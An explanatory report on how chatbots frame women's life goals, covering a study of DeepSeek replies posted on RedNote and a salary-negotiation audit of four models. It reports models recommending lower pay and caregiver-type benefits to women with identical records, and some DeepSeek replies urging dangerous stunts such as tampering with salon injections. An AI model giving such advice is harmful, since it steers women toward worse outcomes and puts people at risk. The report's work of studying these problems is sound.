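# How language models frame women's life goals and the ways to reach them

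## What does it mean for advice to be gendered?

Advice is gendered when it changes with the gender of the person who asks, or when it rests on assumptions about what a woman's or a man's life should look like. Parents, teachers and magazines have long given such advice. Chatbots now give it too, and researchers have begun to examine the advice women get from chatbots about work, money, marriage and how to live. Most of that research dates from 2025 and 2026.

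*When LLMs Enter Everyday Feminism on Chinese Social Media* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) collects and analyses replies from the chatbot DeepSeek that users posted on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. One of the questions they had asked it was "How can women live a life without regrets?" Any answer has to choose goals, such as a career, a marriage, children or time to oneself, and name some means of reaching them. It also implies that something stands in the way, even if it never says what. If a reply tells women to save money, learn a marketable skill and keep their emotions steady, the goal is security, the means is discipline, and the obstacle is whatever the reader has so far failed to do. A different reply could start from the pension a woman loses when she takes years off to raise children, and the rest of the advice would change as a result.

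### How a chatbot picks up the asker's gender

A large language model (LLM) is a system, trained on text, that writes replies to prompts. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each run on one. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for every possible next word. Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the second, developers adjust it to produce good replies, for instance by training it on questions paired with ideal answers or by having another model grade its attempts. Even if nobody writes a rule about women at either stage, what people have written about women's and men's lives can shape the model's predictions, and so can the developers' idea of a good reply.

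Every word of the prompt feeds into the prediction, so any hint of gender, called a gender cue, can shift the reply. A cue can be explicit, such as "I am a 35-year-old woman", or implicit, such as a first name or a pronoun. Many chatbots also store facts from earlier conversations, so a woman who mentioned her husband in March may get advice in June that takes him into account, even though her new request gives no sign of her gender. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), a study of job negotiation, tested both statements and names, but neither reproduces the months of personal detail that a regular user's chatbot may hold.

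A question about women is also different from a question by a woman. If a man asks "How can women live a life without regrets?", the reply is still about women. If someone called Emily asks "How can I live a life without regrets?", her gender may or may not affect the reply. Only a comparison with the reply to someone called Matthew who asks the same question would show whether it did.

### How many people ask, and how many of them are women

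Estimates vary a good deal with what counts as advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and found that people sought personal guidance in about 6%. Health and wellness made up 27% of these, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The study counted only people asking what they themselves should do, not requests for opinions in general terms, so the RedNote question might not have qualified. Anthropic gives no breakdown by gender, and Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public.

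The figures for ChatGPT are further apart. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025 and put only 1.9% under relationships and personal reflection. Their much larger category of "Practical Guidance", at about 29%, mixes life advice with tutoring, workout plans and how-to questions. In November 2026 the New York Times reported on an internal OpenAI document. According to a summary of that story, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026), about 15% of conversations sought life advice, and nearly half of those concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems, which would be around 7% of all conversations. Some of the increase may be real growth, but the two figures do not establish a trend, because one counts messages and the other counts conversations, and their categories differ.

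Women now use chatbots about as much as men do. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 50% of men and 47% of women ever use them. Two years earlier, men led by 11 points. Men are still more likely to use them daily (27% against 20%). On ChatGPT, users with typically feminine names now make up more than half of those whose gender the company can infer, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

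Women seem slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for personal advice. Pew found that 11% of women and 8% of men turn to them for emotional support or advice. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults. Of those who used LLMs at least weekly, 31% did so at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, which included talking through relationship problems and getting help with important decisions. Women were more likely than men to report this. Trust was lower on personal relationships than on other subjects, with 38% of all respondents trusting LLMs at least somewhat on relationships, compared with 67% on health.

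The Korean journalist 김 (2026), however, reports in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대* that a survey by the Washington Post and Elon University found 27% of American respondents took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots, at similar rates for men and women. A modest difference between the sexes probably exists, and its size depends on the wording of the question. All three surveys ask about personal or emotional matters, so a woman who asks a chatbot what salary to request might answer no to each. They are therefore a poor guide to how many women get career or money advice from chatbots.

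### Kabeer's account of empowerment

Zhang and colleagues break advice into parts for comparison, using a framework from the social economist Naila Kabeer. In *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, Kabeer (1999) defines empowerment as the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices gain it. In *Gender equality and women's empowerment*, Kabeer (2005) gives examples of these choices, such as where to live, whether and whom to marry, and whether to have children. Someone who has always had these choices may be powerful but is not empowered in this sense, because empowerment involves a change.

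The ability to choose has three parts. Resources are the conditions that make choice possible, including money, skills, contacts and legal rights. Agency is the ability to set goals and act on them. Achievements are the outcomes.

A woman who wants to return to paid work two years after having a child might have resources such as a qualification, a nursery place, some savings and a partner who can leave work at five. She exercises agency when she decides to return, argues for it at home and negotiates her hours. The achievement is the job. An outsider can't tell much from the job alone. Kabeer observes that waged work is far better evidence of empowerment when a woman takes it up for a new opportunity or greater self-reliance than when she sells her labour in distress. Researchers disagree about how far, if at all, paid work empowers women. In *Paid Work, Women's Empowerment and Gender Justice*,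 Kabeer attributes part of the disagreement to the wide variation in jobs' terms and conditions.

Advice links the three parts into a pathway. For example, "Take an evening course, plan your applications week by week, and you will be back in work by spring" connects a resource (the course) and a kind of action (planning) to an achievement (the job). Another pathway to the same job might involve asking a partner to do half the nursery runs, or joining colleagues to press the employer for childcare.

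Two further points in Kabeer's article bear on advice. First, a real choice needs alternatives that exist and that people can see exist. A chatbot cannot supply a nursery place, but it can mention an option or leave it out, and a woman cannot choose an option she never hears of. Second, Kabeer distinguishes effective agency, which makes a woman better at the role she already has, from transformative agency, which lets her act on the restrictive parts of the role itself. Advice to get up at five to finish the housework before the office opens would make the returning mother more effective, while advice to renegotiate who does the housework would be closer to transformative.

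### Explanations, roles and wording

Suppose the same woman is back at work and her employer passes her over for promotion. In an individual explanation, the cause is her own choices, effort or traits. Perhaps she let her skills go stale or did not speak up. In a structural explanation, the cause is institutions, laws, norms or discrimination. Perhaps the firm promotes people who can stay late and expects mothers not to. Both explanations can be true at once. The choice of explanation matters because it usually implies a remedy. If the problem lies in her, the remedy is self-optimisation, which treats a better life as the product of one's own discipline, planning and skills.

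Individual advice is defensible because the person asking needs something she can do this week, and she cannot rewrite her firm's promotion rules by then. Kabeer grants that changes in individual women's consciousness and agency are an important starting point, but argues that on their own they do little to stop inequality from reproducing itself. Advice can also be practical without blaming the reader, for example by suggesting a course of action while mentioning that the promotion rules favour people without children.

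Advice may also assume a division of labour, such as the traditional one in which men are breadwinners and women are caregivers who look after home and family. Researchers can measure how strongly a term suggests either role without relying on their own intuition. Born and colleagues, for example, had 500 US adults rate 25 employment terms in this way, including parental leave and stock options.

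Advice can be gendered in its wording, whatever goals it recommends. Agentic language emphasizes achievement and independence, while communal language emphasizes warmth and cooperation. "Driven" and "supportive" are both compliments in a job reference, but they may lead to different jobs. Kabeer describes a similar pattern in school curricula, which portray girls as passive, modest and shy and boys as assertive, brave and ambitious. She argues that this limits the futures girls can imagine for themselves. Advice with agentic wording can still have conventional goals. For example, a reply can encourage a woman to be ambitious and competitive but still be based on the assumption that she will marry and run the household.

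### Two ways to study the advice

Some researchers study the advice through feminist critical discourse analysis, a close reading in which they code texts by hand and ask how the wording upholds or questions gendered power. In the DeepSeek study, two coders read a batch of replies independently, compared notes and agreed on a codebook. They then marked each achievement a reply put forward, the resources it mentioned and the kind of action it prescribed. Researchers can use this method on long, open-ended answers and can also notice what a reply leaves out.

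Zhang and colleagues' reading of DeepSeek's advice to women cannot show that men get different advice. If DeepSeek tells women to plan harder and collect certificates, it may well tell men the same, in which case the advice reflects a general tendency to recommend self-improvement. The reading also depends on the coders' judgement about whether a goal such as earning one's own money accepts existing arrangements or challenges them. The study used screenshots that users had chosen to post, sometimes without the full prompt or the earlier conversation, so its material is a good record of what circulated on RedNote but weaker evidence of how DeepSeek behaves in general.

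An audit experiment supplies the missing comparison. Researchers send a model prompts that differ only in one feature, here gender, and compare the replies. They repeat each prompt many times because a model's answers vary between runs. If the averages still differ, the gender cue caused the difference. If the prompts express no preferences, the design also rules out sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm what the user already believes or prefers.

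Audits usually test a narrow request. Born and colleagues asked about job negotiations, so their results don't show whether a model assumes that women will marry. Audits also measure only differences between the advice given to women and men. A model would pass if it suggested the same limited set of goals to both, or if it advised everyone to work longer hours, even though that advice is much easier to follow for someone who doesn't have to pick up children. A difference also doesn't settle whether the model has done something wrong. If women on average ask for flexible hours more often than men, a model that suggests them to every woman is treating individuals by the average of their group. Economists call this statistical discrimination, whether or not the average is accurate.

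Audits can run to tens of thousands of queries, enough to make even a trivial difference statistically significant. The size of the difference is therefore more informative, and studies commonly report it as an odds ratio or as Cohen's d. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's, so 1 means no difference. In the UK survey, the odds ratio for men seeking personal support was 0.68, meaning their odds were about 32% lower than women's. If 35% of women sought such support, about 27% of otherwise similar men would. Cohen's d divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the individual values. If a model recommended $2,000 more to men on average, and its recommendations typically varied by $10,000, d would be 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

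## What goals, and what routes to them, does DeepSeek give women who ask how to live well?

DeepSeek mostly gave women goals that they could pursue without anyone around them having to change, such as better health, a promotion, savings and a well-run family. It mostly advised them to reach these goals through discipline and planning. Zhang and colleagues drew this conclusion from 139 of its replies. They classed 79% of the goals as adapting to existing structures and 21% as pursuing power and rights. The result holds under several ways of counting. However, the replies were ones that people chose to post on one platform in early 2025, and many of the questions already asked for self-improvement.

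### "Women's growth" on RedNote

RedNote, or Xiaohongshu, has around 100 million monthly users. About 70% are women, and most are between 18 and 35. Some use the hashtag "women's growth", which covers topics such as getting promoted, deciding when to marry, keeping calm and choosing feminist books. DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, and users were soon asking it about these topics and posting screenshots of the replies.

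Researchers call much of this activity everyday feminism. Women write about ordinary experiences of family, relationships, work and their own bodies, such as being the only one to clear the table at New Year, often without calling themselves feminists. Other women recognize what they describe. In *Without AI, I Would Never Share This Online*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 women who had posted chatbot conversations about such experiences on RedNote. They contrast everyday feminism with movements such as #MeToo, in which the number of people speaking gives each of them some safety that a woman posting on her own about her mother or her boss doesn't have.

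The interview study cites earlier research in which even calls for more women's toilets set off a fierce backlash on Chinese social media. In *How do women negotiate feminist ideas across Chinese social media platforms?*, Xu (2025) interviewed 30 ordinary users and found that censorship was pervasive, but that the way platforms govern content and hostility from other people also limited what they could discuss. Zhang and colleagues describe everyday feminism in China as acceptable yet fragile. Talk of growth is probably one of its safer forms, because a post about becoming more capable need not accuse anybody.

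### What people asked

The researchers searched RedNote for "women's growth" together with "DeepSeek" from ten new accounts, because the platform shows different accounts partly different results. They also kept posts about "women's awakening" and "female independence" that came up in these searches. They gathered 2,245 posts, or 819 without duplicates, and then discarded 389. Most of the discarded posts had nothing to do with women's growth, only passed on prompts for others to use, or did not involve an exchange with DeepSeek. The remaining 430 date from January to May 2025. Women wrote at least 247 of them and men at least 26. The other users did not give a gender.

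In 313 of the 430 posts (73%), users wanted help planning some part of their lives. In 98 they wanted to understand something, such as why so many swear words refer to women, or what the Japanese feminist Chizuko Ueno argues. Users wanted comfort in the remaining 19, including one in which a girl with low self-esteem about her body read DeepSeek's reply aloud on video and was moved to tears.

Many of the planning questions already contained a goal and asked only how to reach it, such as "How can a 30-year-old woman marry into a wealthy family?" Of the questions about a particular area of life, 59 were about relationships and family, 46 about inner strength, 27 about knowledge, 23 about careers, 11 about looks and 8 about physical health. The largest group, with 139 posts, didn't specify an area of life. These users asked how women should navigate their thirties, how ordinary girls can quickly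 improve themselves, or how to become a "high-quality woman".

The researchers analysed only the advice in this last group, reasoning that an open question leaves both the choice of worthwhile goals and the ways to reach them up to DeepSeek. The 139 replies total about 114,000 Chinese characters, or roughly 820 each. The coders extracted 842 achievements from them, about six per reply.

### The goals

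The coders classed a goal as adapting to existing structures if the reply presented it without acknowledging the barriers behind gender inequality. A goal pursued power and rights if the reply questioned, resisted or tried to change the norms that keep women unequal. A plain recommendation to seek promotion would therefore be adapting, while a recommendation to seek promotion and challenge the firm's bias against mothers would not. Zhang and colleagues counted 666 adapting goals and 176 that pursued power and rights, spread very unevenly across areas of life:

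| Area of life | All goals | Adapt to existing structures | Pursue power and rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and health | 158 | 158 | 0 |
| Career and work | 112 | 103 | 9 |
| Social relations | 112 | 82 | 30 |
| Marriage and family | 109 | 95 | 14 |
| Learning and knowledge | 100 | 93 | 7 |
| Identity and voice | 93 | 0 | 93 |
| Money | 90 | 67 | 23 |
| Emotional well-being | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Total | 842 | 666 | 176 |

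In career and work, 103 of the 112 goals concerned moving up, for instance by becoming "highly competitive". The replies seldom mentioned leadership or political authority, which men have traditionally dominated. So DeepSeek encouraged ambition, but usually to do well under rules that other people had set. But a handful of replies urged women to recognize discrimination at work and to turn from "rule adapters" into "rule makers".

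Money goals had a similar slant. In 67 of 90 cases the aim was to be financially capable, build a steady income or run a side business. The businesses DeepSeek proposed were often conventionally feminine, such as a woman selling her own drawings or crafts, or posting about fashion on social media. Made in China Journal's *Blogging on the 'Little Red Book'* describes how the Chinese government's 2015 "Internet Plus" policy promoted mass entrepreneurship online, and how a "She Economy" grew up in which women are important as both consumers and entrepreneurs. The Chinese text used to train DeepSeek presumably includes a lot of encouragement to women to sell things online, although nobody has traced DeepSeek's suggestions to particular sources.

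In the other 23 money goals, DeepSeek presented economic autonomy as a condition for making one's own choices in life. The two kinds of goal may involve the same job and savings account, but the reason for earning differs. A woman might want a second income because prices are rising, or because she wants to be able to leave her husband.

On marriage and family, 95 of the 109 goals were adapting. DeepSeek often assumed that women would marry, and gave them the goals of limiting the risks of marriage, for example with a prenuptial agreement, and serving the family well. One reply described women as "reliable carriers sustaining family operations". A prenuptial agreement may be sound advice for a woman who is about to marry, but as an answer to how women should live, it skips the decision whether to marry, which is one of the strategic choices in Kabeer's definition of empowerment. DeepSeek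 did reopen that decision in the other 14 goals, where it urged women to resist labels such as "good wife and loving mother" or "obedient daughter".

Friendship and learning also appeared mainly as means to something else. Of 112 social goals, 82 were about building a network, and these emphasized "useful connections" rather than care or solidarity. The other 30 concerned boundaries, such as refusing emotional manipulation. Of 100 learning goals, 93 involved practical skills and knowledge, and the replies offered little to a woman who simply wanted to enjoy a subject. The remaining seven concerned critical awareness of women's position, and one reply included studying feminist theory as a way to build it.

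The exception is identity, where all 93 goals were aimed at power and rights, 86 by redefining who a woman is and seven by subverting norms. One reply contained a warning about "social scripting" and described marriage, childbearing and devotion as expectations attached to a role, "not life answers". A few replies suggested becoming a feminist advocate or campaigning for women's rights.

This one area supplies more than half of all goals about power and rights (93 of 176). Outside it, only 83 of 749 goals (11%) are of this kind. DeepSeek therefore questioned convention much more often when the subject was a woman's sense of herself than when it was her job, marriage or money.

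It is unclear how often a single reply combined the two kinds of goal. On average, each reply contained nearly five adapting goals and just over one that pursued power and rights. Most replies may have included a little of both, or a minority may have focused on power and rights while the rest were conventional. The difference matters to a woman who sees only one reply, because she will probably find at least one alternative in it if most replies are mixed.

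### The three routes

Zhang and colleagues then looked at how each reply connected resources and actions to a goal. They found three recurring pathways, which they call self-optimisation within structures (666 cases), strategic resistance (74) and direct challenge (102).

In the self-optimisation framing, a woman is expected to acquire the resources she needs through her own effort. Of the 666 cases, 480 prescribed self-regulation and carrying out tasks, and the other 186 prescribed planning and setting goals. One reply, for example, laid out a career plan that called for technical skills such as programming in Python or financial modelling, softer skills such as project management, and professional certificates. It told the reader to acquire these by listing her skills in a spreadsheet and drawing up an annual plan for improving them. The goal was a promotion to project manager within three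 years and a 70% rise in salary.

A rise of 70% over three years is about 19% a year. Some people manage that, and better qualifications do improve a woman's chance of promotion. But no step in the plan depends on anyone else's decision, and the reply made no allowance for her employer having no vacancy or preferring a man for the post. If she earns the certificates and is never promoted, the only explanation the plan offers is that she should have done more.

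Other replies on this route were harsher. One called poverty an "Original Sin" and told readers to stop watching dramas at the weekend and take on bookkeeping jobs, or tutor people for a junior accounting exam at a starting rate of 100 yuan an hour. It set a target of a side income worth 30% of the main one and counted anything less as a failure. A woman who earns 6,000 yuan a month would need another 1,800 yuan, which would take 18 hours of tutoring, or about four hours every weekend. That depends on finding enough pupils, and a woman with small children may not have the time. One commenter pointed out that employers will not interview a candidate who has passed the accounting exam if she is unmarried and childless.

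DeepSeek's replies about anxiety and childbearing follow the same approach. One recommended a "Mental First Aid Kit" of mindfulness apps, playlists and counselling hotlines, which cost little and may help but don't address the source of the anxiety. Another told women without a reliable partner by 35 to begin egg freezing or plan for single motherhood immediately to avoid later regret. Zhang and colleagues object that this reply left out the high cost of fertility treatment, treated reproduction as a woman's concern alone and played on fears about age. It is perhaps their clearest example of planning advice that could add to the pressure on the reader.

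Strategic resistance also involves planning, but the reply acknowledges that other people or institutions stand in the way. In one answer about work, the achievement was overcoming discrimination, and the resources were mentors and allies who support gender equality, facts and figures, and the company's procedures or the law. The answer advised the reader to ask clearly for raises, promotions and a place on important projects, to answer bias with evidence and, if necessary, to defend her rights through formal channels.

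Like the promotion plan, this advice encourages a woman to aim for higher pay and prepare for it. But it also allows for a manager who treats her unfairly, and suggests what she can do if that happens. She still has to gather the evidence and run the risk of complaining. As Zhang and colleagues observe, the burden of resistance remains mainly on the individual.

This route also includes smaller acts of refusal. One reply warned of the "good girl trap" and suggested that a woman who finds it hard to say no could say she needs time to think. Another recommended reading Ueno and the American writer bell hooks to see women's predicament as changeable rather than fated. Of the 74 cases, 39 relied on planning, 30 set boundaries and five involved collective action (calculated by subtraction from the published totals).

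Direct challenge rejects the norm itself. In one reply, the achievement was a life free of age deadlines, in which women need not marry before 30 or have children before 35 and could start again at any time through a new career, study abroad, a business or a divorce. The action was to give oneself permission, and the reply named no resources. But a 34-year-old who wants to divorce and study abroad needs money for tuition, somewhere to live and perhaps a lawyer, and one who wants to start a business needs capital and something to fall back on if it fails. Kabeer's framework highlights this gap, because an option a woman cannot afford does little to widen her choices.

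This kind of advice may still help, since someone who believes that her life is over at 35 may need to hear that it isn't before she can use a practical plan. But DeepSeek rarely gave encouragement and practical help together. Only 74 of the 842 pieces of advice (9%), those classed as strategic resistance, both challenged existing arrangements and offered some means of carrying out the challenge. DeepSeek mentioned resources in 740 pieces, nearly always for goals that fitted existing arrangements. The remaining 102 match the number on the direct-challenge route. This suggests that the researchers came close to defining that route by its lack of resources, so the lack should not count as a separate finding.

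The age example also conflicts with the egg-freezing one, because DeepSeek treated 35 as a deadline in one reply and told women to ignore such deadlines in the other. Without the full prompts, readers cannot tell whether the two users asked for different things or the model's answers varied between occasions.

Most of the direct challenges (95 of 102) were about redefining one's identity. The other seven proposed stunts that Zhang and colleagues consider potentially harmful and, in some cases, criminal. One reply urged women to paint feminist graffiti in the Tokyo subway and replace the slimming injections in Seoul beauty salons with edible ink. This reads more like surreal verse than a plan, and a user may have asked for something outrageous. But tampering with injections is dangerous, and some commenters on such replies warned others not to imitate them.

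### Why the replies almost never suggest acting together

Only five of the 842 pieces of advice involved collective action, such as joining other women to press for a change. The need for advice that one person can act on does not fully explain this, because many of these users asked how "women" should live, and an answer to that could easily mention a trade union, a parents' group or a legal campaign.

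Chinese controls on speech may be part of the reason. Because of them, developers may train a model to avoid sensitive subjects, platforms may remove posts, and users may decide not to publish a reply that could get them into trouble. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that moderation of training data and output, commercial incentives and state regulation all affect how far a model can disclose its own values and assumptions. They cannot separate these influences with their data.

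Official campaigns suggest what is risky to post in China. In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a two-month campaign against content that incites antagonism or amplifies pessimism. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* (2025) lists family trauma, women's hostility towards unfaithful men and mockery of bosses among the subjects flagged as negative. The government, which is trying to raise the birth rate, ran another campaign at Lunar New Year in February 2026, when relatives traditionally question young people about marriage and children. The Star's *China cracks down on anti-marriage social media content during Lunar New Year* (2026) reports that the regulator wanted platforms to remove posts that incited "gender antagonism" or exaggerated fear of marriage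 and anxiety about childbirth. Lingua Sinica adds that a campaign shortly before International Women's Day also covered speech promoting a life without marriage or children.

The rules can cover even very mild remarks. China Leadership Monitor describes how Xiao Pa, a Uyghur comedian, spent two days in bed with a high fever before the 2026 holiday and joked on Weibo that having a husband and children would have meant getting up to cook for them. Weibo suspended the account, saying the comment incited gender antagonism and anxiety about marriage. The joke was the kind of structural observation about who does the housework that strategic resistance or direct challenge might include.

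Other reports from November 2026 suggest that the pressure has continued. China Digital Times' *Translation* (2026) carries a post by the feminist blogger Elephant's Foot Vase about being pressured by the Women's Federation, an official body, through the blogger's father. *美워싱턴포스트 "중국 정부가 '안티페미' 부채질"*, by the Korean journalist 곽 (2026), relays a Washington Post report that the authorities block feminist accounts and tolerate anti-feminist ones.

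All of these events took place after Zhang and colleagues collected their posts, so they can't have removed anything from the sample. They are evidence of the general climate, which earlier users would have known too. But the sample contains 47 posts that asked DeepSeek to help criticize gender norms and 46 that discussed feminist ideas, and all of them were still online in May 2025, so feminist talk was clearly possible on RedNote. The same may not be true of calls to organize, but testing that would require asking DeepSeek the same questions directly and comparing its answers with those of models from other countries.

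### Testing the figures

The study reports a share of 79.1% for both adapting goals and self-optimisation. These are one finding, because Zhang and colleagues assigned every adapting goal to the self-optimisation route and every other goal to one of the remaining two routes. The analysis of routes adds the split of the other 176 cases into 74 with resources and 102 without, and the kinds of action prescribed in the replies.

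The share of adapting goals also depends on what counts as adapting. Every goal about the body or the emotions was counted as adapting, although sleeping well and controlling one's temper are sensible aims even in an equal society. Leaving out those two areas reduces the share to 71% (440 of 616). Earning one's own money is another doubtful case, because it can give a woman the power to refuse a bad marriage. If all the money goals were counted as pursuing power, the share across the full set would also be 71% (599 of 842). Making both changes reduces it to 61%. Leaving out the identity goals, which may be little more than encouragement, raises it to 89%. Adapting goals are the majority under all of these counts, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

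Other coders might have categorised the passages differently. The two coders settled their disagreements in weekly meetings, with help from co-authors, but the article's methods section does not report how often they had agreed beforehand. That figure would be useful because the crucial judgement is whether a passage acknowledges a barrier, and many passages only hint at one. The researchers disclose that all seven of them are Chinese academics committed to gender equality, with higher education and lives spent mainly in big cities. They note that women in rural areas or with limited literacy might read the replies differently. They consulted feminists outside academia but do not mention consulting women who reject the label "feminist". Their supplementary material includes the full codebooks, so others can inspect the categories.

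The wording of the questions is a more serious concern. Someone who asks how ordinary girls can "quickly improve themselves" already assumes that the girls are what should change. DeepSeek could have questioned this, but a list of habits and skills directly answers her question. The search term "women's growth" selects for questions like hers. DeepSeek users on Chinese social media also tend to want practical help. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of people who use the model for fortune-telling, analysed 23,340 comments and found that users rarely asked about abstract spiritual matters. They wanted to manage everyday anxieties, and some asked about a possible pregnancy or lost earphones. Some of the emphasis on self-optimisation in the RedNote replies therefore probably comes from the users. A fair test would be to ask the model neutral questions, such as "What makes a good life for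 a woman?", and see whether that emphasis changes.

The count of goals also left out the posts most likely to draw structural explanations. These were 98 posts that invited DeepSeek to discuss society, with questions about topics such as distorted beauty standards or schools of feminism. The count also excluded 174 planning questions about a particular area of life. Some of those were very conventional, like the one about marrying into a wealthy family, while others asked how women could escape social norms. Excluding these posts made sense for a study of the goals that DeepSeek supplies unprompted, but it means that the 79% describes replies to about a third of the posts. DeepSeek may well say more about discrimination when someone asks about it, but a woman who blames herself rather than her firm is less likely to ask.

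Users' choices about what to post may also skew the sample. Women in the interview study by Zhang and colleagues described an unwritten rule on RedNote that posts should be useful to others, by offering advice, practical steps or a story of personal growth. Step-by-step plans fit this rule well, so self-optimisation may be more common among the replies people shared than among all of DeepSeek's replies. But selection could also make it less common. The same women valued replies that connected their own experience to wider social or psychological patterns, and one shared a conversation because DeepSeek had suggested an idea that was new to her, that a single woman could take an active part in community life. Striking or rebellious replies may also make better posts than sensible ones. Finding out which effect is larger would require a sample of replies that users did not post.

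Without the prompts, readers cannot tell how much of the advice was a response to what users had told DeepSeek. The advice on a prenuptial agreement may reflect a user's mention of her fiancé rather than an assumption that all women marry, and the spreadsheet may have been a response to a request for a three-year career plan. The replies also date from the chatbot's first months, and later versions may answer differently.

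The posts only hint at what the missing comparison with men might show. Two users complained that DeepSeek told women who described toxic relationships to "give him space", but advised men in similar situations to document evidence and contact the authorities. If that pattern were general, it would be a serious fault, because it would steer women away from protection that the model recommends to men. Two complaints among 430 posts cannot establish that it is general, particularly as the men's and women's accounts may have differed in other ways.

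## Do women and men with the same record get the same advice on pay and money?

Women often get different advice from men with the same record. In a 2026 audit of advice on job negotiations, all four models recommended lower salaries to women than to men with identical qualifications. The average gaps ranged from about $1,600 to $16,000 a year. The models also advised women to negotiate for different things than men. Women get slightly more cautious investment advice too, but mostly because women and men write different things in their prompts.

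### How the negotiation audit worked

Born and colleagues ran two experiments with 86,000 queries. They designed Study 1 to be realistic and based its prompts on a trial in which mid-career and senior professionals used an AI negotiation coach on executive courses at two US universities. Each prompt came from a fictional candidate, aged 35 or 45, who was a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant and said they were a woman or a man. The prompts gave little other information and left open what the advice should cover. The researchers extracted the recommended salaries from the 6,000 open-ended replies, along with 139,151 phrases naming something to negotiate, and sorted the phrases into categories such as parental leave and stock options.

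Open-ended replies are hard to compare because one may list four things to negotiate and another fifteen, so the researchers set a standard task in Study 2. They preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They sent 20,000 queries to each of four models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They asked for a target salary, a salary range and a ranking of 25 employment terms by priority. This time no prompt stated the candidate's gender, and the only cues were a first name and matching pronouns.

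In both studies the women and men had the same qualifications, experience and job. None of them mentioned a partner, children or any preference about how to work.

### The salary gap

In Study 1 the recommended salary was higher for men in all six combinations of occupation and age, by $2,408 on average. In Study 2 the average gap was $5,820, and every model favoured men. The larger gap in Study 2 does not mean that a name has a stronger effect than an open statement of gender, because the prompts and tasks also differed.

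The pooled gap of $5,820 is a poor guide to what any particular user would experience. The gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B but $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since each model received the same number of queries, the pooled figure is roughly the average of the four models' gaps, and Claude's makes up about two-thirds of their total. Without Claude, the average would fall to about $2,500. Weighting each model by its number of users would also give a different figure. Born and colleagues therefore report each model's gap separately and emphasize that all four run in the same direction.

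A single user would struggle to detect even the larger gaps, because a model's recommendations also vary from one run to the next. Cohen's d, which measures a gap relative to that variation, ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 across the models. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time at a d of 0.14 and about 65% of the time at 0.56, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

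The models also gave men wider salary ranges to negotiate within. Claude's ranges spanned $60,596 for men and $53,704 for women, and GPT-5.4-mini's spanned $57,618 for men and $55,093 for women. Born and colleagues interpret this as the models encouraging men to consider a broader set of outcomes. Part of the difference may come from men's higher salary targets, since a range of plus or minus 15% gets wider as the salary rises.

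A small difference in starting pay can grow, because employers usually calculate raises as a percentage. Suppose a woman asks for $5,820 less than an equally qualified man, the employer agrees to both requests, and both get raises of 3% a year. She earns $5,820 less in the first year and about $7,600 less in the tenth, for a total loss of about $66,700 over the ten years. With Llama's gap the loss would be about $18,300, and with Claude's about $182,400. These sums depend on both candidates following the advice, which the audit did not test, and on the employer paying what they ask. A firm with fixed pay bands might offer them the same salary whatever they asked for.

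### What to ask for besides salary

In Study 1, standard benefits such as health insurance and retirement plans came up about equally often for women and men, but less standard terms differed by gender. Women received 80% of mentions of childcare support, 69% of mentions of parental leave, and 68% of mentions of mental health support and wellness programmes. Men received 89% of mentions of client engagement, 64% of mentions of severance packages, and 61% of mentions of stock options and other equity.

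These percentages show how the mentions of each term were split between the sexes, but not how common the term was. If childcare support appeared in 40 of the replies to women and 10 of the replies to men, women would receive 80% of the mentions even though nearly every reply left it out. The ranking task in Study 2 avoids this problem, because the model had to place all 25 terms every time. The largest differences were as follows:

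| Employment term | Odds ratio, women compared with men | Chance of a high rank for a woman if a man's chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Technology and equipment | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
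| Stock options or other equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Ratios above 1 mean a higher rank for women, and ratios below 1 mean a higher rank for men. The last column gives an approximate example for each ratio. If a model put remote work in the top half of the list for half of the men, it would do so for about 70% of the women. If it put stock options in the top half for half of the men, it would do so for only about 38% of the women.

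Across the full list, the models ranked 10 terms significantly higher for women and 14 significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no significant difference. The 24 differences depend on each other, because a ranking has a fixed number of places. If remote work and parental leave move up a woman's list, other terms, such as office equipment, have to move down, even if the model doesn't particularly associate them with gender. Born and colleagues describe many of the individual effects as modest.

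The overall pattern is clearer than most of the single effects, and it follows the traditional division between breadwinners and caregivers. The 500 US adults who rated the terms scored each one from −10 (strongly associated with breadwinners) to +10 (strongly associated with caregivers). These ratings had a correlation of −0.71 with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. This means that the more people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models tended to favour it for men relative to women. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed, and 0 would mean no relationship. With only 25 terms, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45), but even the weaker end of that interval is a substantial relationship, and the pattern appeared in all four models.

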